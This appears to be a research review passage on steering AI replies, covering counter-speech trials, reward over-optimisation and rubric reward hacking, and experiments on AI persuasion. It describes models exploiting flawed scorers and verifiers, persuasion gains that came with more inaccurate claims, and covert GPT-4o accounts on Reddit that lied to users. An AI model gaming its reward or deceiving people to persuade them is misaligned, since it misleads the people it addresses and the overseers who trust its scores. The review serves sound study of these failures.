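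Bystanders matter partly because their approval spreads a message. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, xenophobic tweets received an average of 1.98 likes in the control group and 0.91 after a perspective-based reply. This result is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.080 after correction for testing several outcomes. Deletions explain part of the drop, because the analysis counts a deleted tweet as having no likes.

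Bystanders' attitudes are a weaker measure than their actions. The title of a field experiment with adolescents, *Less prejudiced but still not intervening* (Borgna, Charitopoulou and Miglio, 2026), describes a gap between the two.

### Trials with people

Hangartner et al., Gennaro et al. and Jahani et al. all assigned messages at random. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel did the same in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), comparing generic replies with replies that a language model tailored to each hateful post. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested a milder kind of de-escalation, in which a model suggested better wording to people arguing about gun policy.

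| Trial | Participants | Message | Main effects, compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic tweets | One reply using empathy, humour or a warning | Empathy: deletions up 8.4 points, 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets in four weeks |
| Bär and colleagues | 2,664 X users who had posted hate | One reply using empathy or a warning, either generic or written by Llama 3 70B | Generic warning: 1.03 fewer hateful posts in two weeks. Model-written empathy: deletions down 2.9 points |
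| Gennaro and colleagues | Senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets in the United States | One reply expressing disapproval or offering a minority's perspective | Perspective: deletions up from 5.1% to 8.7% |
| Jahani and colleagues | 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with hate | Celebrity video adverts over 20 weeks | Hate posts down 2.5%, or 5.5% among people who received the adverts |
| Argyle and colleagues | 1,574 people paired with an opponent on gun policy | Suggested rewording for one person in each treated pair | Partner's rating of the conversation up 4 points, respect for opponents up 2.5 points |

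The results don't support rewarding any one style. In 2021, empathy had the clearest effects and warnings had no consistent effect. In 2024, the generic warning was the only reply that significantly reduced later hateful posts, by about 11 per cent of the control group's average of 9.07. The model's appeals to empathy made people less likely to delete their original posts, and the estimate for the generic appeals was in the same direction. Bär and colleagues, who based their generic messages on the earlier trial, suggest that X had become more hostile in the meantime. If they are right, a reward fitted to one year's behaviour could be out of date a few years later.

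Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the 2021 reduction in xenophobic tweets as about a third, but the p-value for that reduction was 0.056, or 0.112 after correction for testing several outcomes. The evidence for a rise in deletions was stronger, with a p-value of 0.009 before correction and 0.053 after. In the 2024 trial, four of the 18 main comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

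Tailoring the reply to the post didn't help. The model's tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts per person than generic warnings did, and its appeals to empathy raised the toxicity of later posts by 2.8 percentage points relative to generic ones. Bär and colleagues suspect that people recognised the text as machine-written and resented it. They can't confirm this from the experiment, because people wrote the generic messages and a model wrote the tailored ones, so the effects of authorship and tailoring can't be separated.

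In a separate survey of 500 people, respondents recognised the model's warnings as warnings just as often as human-written ones. The model's warnings did worse in the field even though they passed the kind of check that a style or intent classifier makes.

Argyle and colleagues found more encouraging results for changes in style. Their GPT-3 assistant suggested rewordings that restated the other person's point, acknowledged their right to a different view or were more polite. Participants accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, and the accepted messages contained more agreement, acknowledgement and hedging than the originals. In conversations long enough for four suggestions, the respect that the user's conversation partner had for opponents in general rose by about 6 points. People who used the assistant also showed more respect for opponents, but they didn't rate the conversation more highly.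 Neither side's policy views changed more than in ordinary chats.

Several differences could explain why better wording worked here but tailored replies failed on X. The participants had volunteered for a discussion, both sides could respond, and a person chose whether to send each suggestion. The study also measured survey answers, which may be easier to change than what people post. When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining effect.

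Repeated messages had a longer-lasting effect in a Nigerian advertising trial, where about 75 per cent of the reduction in hate posts persisted over the four months after the campaign. Hate posts fell by 3.2 per cent among users whose earlier posts were less hateful than the median, but did not change significantly among the more hateful half. The adverts appeared before people posted, so the trial provides little evidence about how to word a reply.

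The campaign also affected the audience for hateful posts. Jahani and colleagues followed 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. Each extra percentage point of an account's audience that was in the treatment group reduced participants' reposts of its hate by 2.9 per cent. When a hateful poster won't respond to a reply, it may therefore be better to measure how the audience responds.

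None of the trials in the table tested replies produced by reward training or guided decoding, so they offer evidence about which proxies to trust but not about which steering method works better. The four trials on hate speech also did not measure how the people under attack responded.

### What practitioners need

Organisations that deal with online abuse want a scorer to use much more information than the comment and the reply. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 computing papers on counter-speech and reports on focus groups with five organisations that work on gender-based violence. Before discussing any wording, participants asked how old the post was, how many people had seen it, how many followers its author had and whether the author knew the person being attacked.

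The organisations would reply differently depending on the original post and its author. Some favoured sarcasm toward an author with a large following, but a kinder tone toward a young person at risk of radicalisation. One suggested a single reply that shuts down the abuser, offers the target support and educates bystanders, while others had strict policies against engaging the abuser. A reward that only measures politeness would penalise the sarcastic reply and give no credit for the offer of support. Existing datasets are little help because they lack this information about the original post. About 43 per cent of the papers didn't mention which group the hate speech attacked.

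More context also brings risks. Cima and colleagues, whose system used the author's past posts, warn that such histories raise privacy and profiling concerns, and that others could use the same techniques for manipulation. They recommend limits on profiling, human review, disclosure of AI involvement and an opt-out for users. Everyone in one of the focus groups agreed on disclosure. Bär and colleagues posted from accounts that looked like ordinary users' accounts, so their results don't show how people react to replies labeled as AI.

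People may welcome AI help with drafting counter-speech more than automatic replies. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites earlier research in which people hesitated to use counter-speech written entirely by AI because it removed their own voice and seemed inauthentic. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a study from the German research institute bidt, identifies a role for AI in detecting hate, deciding whether and how to respond, writing the response and handling the aftermath, particularly for people with little experience.

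Most reward designs only compare one reply with another and do not consider whether to reply at all. Participants in the focus groups warned that answering an old post can bring it new attention, so it is sometimes better not to reply. A selection system could include "no reply" among its candidates and score it by how similar threads develop without intervention. The control group of a randomised trial provides this information.

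## What happens when a learned score is optimised too hard

A learned score can be accurate on average and still be a poor target for optimisation. A reply can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and both reward training and guided decoding favour high scores whatever the reason. As optimisation gets stronger, overrated replies can make up more of the output. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

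Suppose the scorer is wrong about one of the four replies, D ("You may have been robbed, and I'm sorry, but most people there are honest"). D scores 3, but its true value is 0, perhaps because the commenter reads the apology as mockery. The other three scores are correct.

| System | Share of D | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Target, β = 2 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
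| Target, β = 1 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.11 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 0.08 |

Steering helps down to about β = 1, because the benefit of fewer insults outweighs the harm of more D's. Below that, D mostly displaces C, the best reply. The gain is gone by β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the system is much worse than the base model. The mean score improves steadily throughout, so an operator who watched only that score would miss the decline.

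With best-of-n, quality also rises and then falls as n grows, peaking at n = 6. That peak is higher than the tilt's only because the score overrates D rather than C. If the score overrated C and were accurate for D, the tilt would beat best-of-6 at about the same mean score.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality at many strengths of optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of replies and labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either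 best-of-n or PPO, and scored the output with the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2bd = 0, which gives d = a/(2b) and a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it means a − b log d − b = 0, which gives d = exp(a/b − 1) and a gain of b·exp(a/b − 1). Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 drafts, and be no better than the base model at 16 nats.

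Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so a better base model doesn't make up for a weak scorer.

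Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike the ones the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the true value rises on average by half a point for each point gained in the score.

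DPO can be over-optimised even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't stop the over-optimisation.

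Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true values of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution, they prove that the gain can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true values and p the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the base model can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

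Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. When the labels had no noise, this curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the experiment supports sharply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40 per cent. The results held for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which they simulated by reweighting samples. They didn't train a language model against the scores or use human preferences.

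### Whether guided decoding is safer

Guided decoding optimises the same imperfect score, so it can fail in the same way. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the mean true value changes direction at most once as the steering gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", although it allows for scorers that never cause reward hacking.

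The theorem is more useful for tuning. Because there is at most one peak, a program can locate it from a sample of replies that have both a score and a true value. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which further drafts stop raising the true value, which is 6 for the four replies. It needs true values for the sample, but these can come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every reply.

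In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made a higher proxy score mean a worse reply, but only within the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy was wrong across the whole range, not steering at all worked best.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* explains the peak with a bound on the true reward lost, which has two main terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more drafts are more likely to include a good reply. The second, the loss from overrated replies, grows as the scorer's typical error times √n. Selecting from 8,192 drafts with a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer lowered a small model's accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6 per cent relative to no selection, while selecting with a 7-billion-parameter scorer raised it by 13.1 per cent.

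A small n limits the harm a bad scorer can do, because best-of-n can't make any reply more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. If the base model writes a certain overrated reply once in 10,000 drafts, best-of-16 returns it at most 0.16 per cent of the time. Reward training has no such cap. A run that samples 100,000 replies will generate that reply about ten times, and can reinforce it until it becomes the model's usual answer.

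Token-by-token guidance is less constrained than selection because its multipliers compound over the length of a reply. PPLM needed extra constraints to keep it from exploiting its own classifier's errors. Scoring only the most likely tokens, as FUDGE and Reward-Augmented Decoding do, prevents some of this. Gao and colleagues didn't test such methods, and listed GeDi-style steering as future work.

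Selection is safer than reinforcement learning mostly because it stops early, so its advantage doesn't hold at every level of optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n peaked and began to decline at a much lower KL than reinforcement learning did. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used at most 64 drafts for selection, while its reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model. In some of the reinforcement-learning runs, a larger reward model scored the output lower even as the training objective improved.

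Guided decoding is also easier to correct, because the operator can lower n or the steering weight before the next reply without retraining. But the operator has to notice the problem first, which requires a measure of quality other than the score.

### KL limits and fresh labels

The most common defence is to limit the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

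A KL penalty can't separate good replies from overrated ones, because it depends only on how likely the base model was to write them. Always answering with D gives a KL divergence of 3 nats, so at β = 1 an error much larger than 3 points would overwhelm the penalty. Changes of style can add even less divergence. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, about 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning the model wrote lists about half the time. If the starting model had also written lists 8 per cent of the time, that change alone would have added only about 0.6 nats.

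Another defence is to collect new labels on the steered model's own output and retrain the scorer. In the example, people would see many D's and could report that they don't work. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting the distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

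so the new labels add b·d·log k. With four rounds, that is 1.39 times b·d. The same formula implies that k rounds multiply the highest attainable gain by k, which can't go on indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. They didn't test it. New labels also can't correct an error that the labellers share. Someone who rates a reply as calming may be as wrong as the scorer about what the hostile commenter does next.

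### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose a second scorer rates all four outputs correctly, giving D its true value of 0. The average score for D falls to 1.5, and the mean true value at β = 0.25 rises from 0.11 to 1.88. If the second scorer also gives D a 3, averaging changes nothing.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on real preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 drafts, they gave their top scores to different drafts more than half the time.

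They then combined five reward models at a time and used each combination for best-of-n selection of summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the starting model.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that all the models shared. A separately prompted language model also favoured the ensembles, but its scores showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

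The ensembles of reward models didn't prevent the shift to lists, because every member rewarded it. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried more cautious ways of combining scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, but these made little difference. When all the members make the same mistake, the standard deviation is small, so subtracting it does little to penalise the mistake.

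A pessimistic method instead puts less trust in a high score when the base model rarely writes the reply. The one in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which charges more for large increases in probability. The best distribution is then

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · max(0, r(x, y) − λ) / β

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, while a KL penalty lets it grow exponentially. For the four replies at β = 1, λ is −0.25, D has a probability of 0.16 and the mean true value is 1.05. A KL penalty tuned to the same mean score, 1.54, gives D a probability of 0.22 and a mean true value of 0.87. But the chi-squared penalty also fails if β is too small. At β = 0.05 it returns D every time.

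A program can sample from this distribution without any training, by drawing drafts and accepting or rejecting them. For a fixed β, the paper proves that performance never falls below a certain level, however many drafts the program draws. With the weak 1.4-billion-parameter scorer, this method raised accuracy on the school maths problems by 0.9 per cent, where best-of-8,192 had lowered it by 5.6. With the 7-billion-parameter scorer, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable, at 12.4 and 13.1 per cent. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because it used the best β for each case but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

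### Rubrics

By 2026, many developers were using rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics are easier to inspect than a single learned score, but the model being trained can learn to exploit them too.

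In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the model had newly earned credit for, and counted a credit as wrong if three frontier models from different companies all rejected it.

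| Verifier | Medical: wrong new credits | Science: wrong new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These estimates are conservative because all three judges had to agree. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

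The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the verifier passed an answer that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of what the criterion required. In counter-speech, a criterion might require a reply to acknowledge the commenter's worry and reject the generalisation. A verifier that accepts the first half alone rewards a reply that seems to agree with the hateful claim.

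Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using other judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. The weak verifier's reward kept rising until about the end of training.

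A strong verifier can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the starting model, but judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Training had made answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, which encourages longer answers with more claims. Their evidence for that explanation is correlational.

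Several groups are working on defences specific to rubrics. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give the judge known biases to see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list but can't add criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. For counter-speech, a developer could add criteria against unsupported claims and needless length. The criterion against unsupported claims is even more important when the reward is for persuasion, because without it a model can score well by inventing convincing facts.

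## Selecting replies for persuasion: experiments with people

Researchers have mostly tested steered counter-speech on classifiers, simulated haters and raters who guess how other people would react. Persuasion research has measured the effect on people directly. In the largest experiments, a scorer chose what a language model said, and participants reported whether they had changed their minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political positions.

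Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the average final agreement of the people the model tried to persuade, minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Comparing with a control group excludes changes that would have happened anyway, which a before-and-after difference would include. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

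### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The scorer was a copy of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations. It predicted, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second of the three experiments and 20 in the third, and the program sent the one with the largest predicted change.

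The paper classes this method as "persuasion post-training", but its glossary also describes it as a re-ranker that picks the best of k replies at each turn. Training changed only the scorer, not the model that talked to participants, so the method is best-of-n, a form of guided decoding. It therefore also works on closed models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, whose weights outsiders can't train.

The paper's main conclusion is that post-training does more for persuasion than model size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computation adds 1.59 points. They compare this with a gap of 3.50 points between two versions of GPT-4o, which they treat as equal in size and different only in OpenAI's undisclosed post-training. "Post-training" in this conclusion therefore covers both a developer's changes to a model and an outsider's selection among its replies.

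The scorer works like V, but on whole turns instead of tokens. It rates an unfinished conversation by how such conversations usually end. Its estimates come from conversations in which nobody selected the later replies, so they may be slightly off when the program selects every reply. The shift away from the base model also adds up over turns. Choosing among 12 candidates moves one reply by at most 1.57 nats, so seven selected replies can move a conversation by up to 11 nats.

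The second experiment tested selection together with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B (8 billion and 405 billion parameters), were each tested unchanged, with fine-tuning, with selection, and with both. Averaged over the two models, selection added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and there was no sign that either method changed the effect of the other. Selection raised the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

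This is good evidence that selection beat imitation here, but it provides little evidence about reward training in general, because the study tested neither reinforcement learning nor preference methods such as DPO. Fine-tuning on successful conversations is closer to the filtered fine-tuning that did worse than GRPO on maths problems, and it used about a sixth as many conversations as the scorer's training did. Some of those conversations may also have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. Separate work applies reinforcement learning to belief shift, using simulated listeners.

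Selection helped commercial models much less. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. The third experiment used more candidates and a different set of models, so the two results don't show how much a larger n helps.

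All the candidates at each turn also came from the same instruction, such as "tell stories" or "give facts". Hackenburg and colleagues expect a scorer to do better if it can choose among candidates from different instructions, and they regard their estimate of selection's effect as a likely lower bound.

### More claims, less accuracy

Each conversation used one of eight randomly assigned persuasion prompts. The most effective prompt, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening and sharing experiences), did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring arguments to the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

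From these results, Hackenburg and colleagues proposed that the models persuade by filling conversations with checkable claims. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models whose developers had done the post-training.

The account fits the information prompt better than it fits selection. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Either the scorer also selected for something else, such as better-chosen claims or a better tone, or each claim added by selection increases persuasion several times as much as one added by a prompt.

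An automated fact-checker, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals, judged 81 per cent of all claims accurate. Most changes that made models more persuasive lowered this share.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
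| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Information prompt | +2.3 over the basic prompt, all models | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025), −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments, relative to other prompts |

The researchers randomised selection, fine-tuning and the prompt, so the differences in persuasion and accuracy are effects of those changes. They also randomly assigned participants to the two versions of GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which part of the post-training made the difference. No experiment randomised the number of claims, and the information prompt may also have changed the tone, structure or length of the replies. The link between claims and persuasion is therefore a correlation between conditions, even though participants were randomly assigned to those conditions.

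The trade-off also does not show that falsehoods persuade. One group talked to a version of the larger Llama model instructed to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional association with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that errors are a by-product of producing many claims quickly, but a 2.5-point increase in inaccuracy is a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade.

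If that is right, an operator could remove many errors without making replies much less persuasive. A program could drop candidates that fail a fact check before the scorer ranks the rest, though the experiments didn't try this.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training. It would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and would rise to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent on average. This is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

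### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, whereas the 2025 experiments had compared models only with one another. It first appeared in June 2026 and reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered the designs and main analyses in advance. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had no persuasion scorer and no special training. In the three experiments on opinions, they followed the information prompt that had worked best in 2025.

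Those three experiments concerned ten UK policy positions, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them best. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The effects in the table are relative to a neutral chat with GPT-4o.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
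| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 paid hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues received a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The gap between the debaters and the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the improvement in the debaters' own persuasiveness was not significant. They made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation than before.

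In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI had a different prompt, with instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations.

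The second experiment also tested why the AI won. One version of the AI had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Without these limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. With them, it averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, and its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to +1.6).

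The researchers assigned the limits at random, so this is stronger evidence that volume matters than the earlier correlation. It still doesn't isolate the effect of claims, since the limits also changed speed and length. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the chat less, though these ratings fell by about half as much.

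Accuracy again seemed to matter little to the listeners. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A rapid stream of unchecked claims is hard to classify as either.

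### Influence outside the experiments

By autumn 2026, several writers were asking why AI persuasion had so little visible effect on public life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that frontier models are superhuman persuaders in studies. Tadepalli argues that the effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, but that they aren't. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and rates current AI between the median person and the median professional. That rating covers much more than typed conversation, including mass persuasion, relationship-building and deception, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion.

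Holding people's attention is the most obvious obstacle. In the 2026 experiments on opinions, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour. Few people will spend that long discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that differences in how many people see a message usually matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

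The participants had also chosen to take part in surveys, and people who would never start such a conversation may respond differently. Outside a survey, people talk politics with friends and others they trust, and an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than these people.

Each participant also heard only one persuader, whereas rival campaigns target the same voters and can use the same models. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The follow-up can't show whether rival arguments or forgetting caused the decline.

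*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will affect politics mainly through means other than persuasion. It argues that AI makes it easier for actors with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and that states can build their preferred narratives into the models they control.

These obstacles are reasons to expect little influence so far, but they don't contradict the experiments. Suppose that a campaign offers a persuasive conversation to a whole electorate and 1 per cent of people accept. With the effects measured in 2026, average opinion would move by 0.13 points at first and by 0.02 points some months later. No opinion poll could detect either change. The lack of visible influence is therefore weak evidence about the persuader's ability, and even weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people had such conversations. As Hackenburg and colleagues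 point out, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some campaigns reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

In one field case, AI did better than an earlier test had suggested. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In the earlier test, OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's written arguments against those of people, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

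The two figures measure different things, and the accounts on Reddit told lies that would be forbidden in an approved experiment, such as claiming to be a rape victim. The forum's users have also asked for counterarguments and intend to read them, which removes the biggest obstacle to persuasion. A more direct test would offer conversations to a random half of a general population, then measure everyone's opinions months later, including those of people who declined.

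## Training persuaders against simulated listeners

The persuasion scorer in the 2025 experiments was trained on conversations with people. Reinforcement learning for persuasion usually uses a simulated listener instead, as training for de-escalation does. The listener model outputs its belief after each message, and the reward is the change in that belief.

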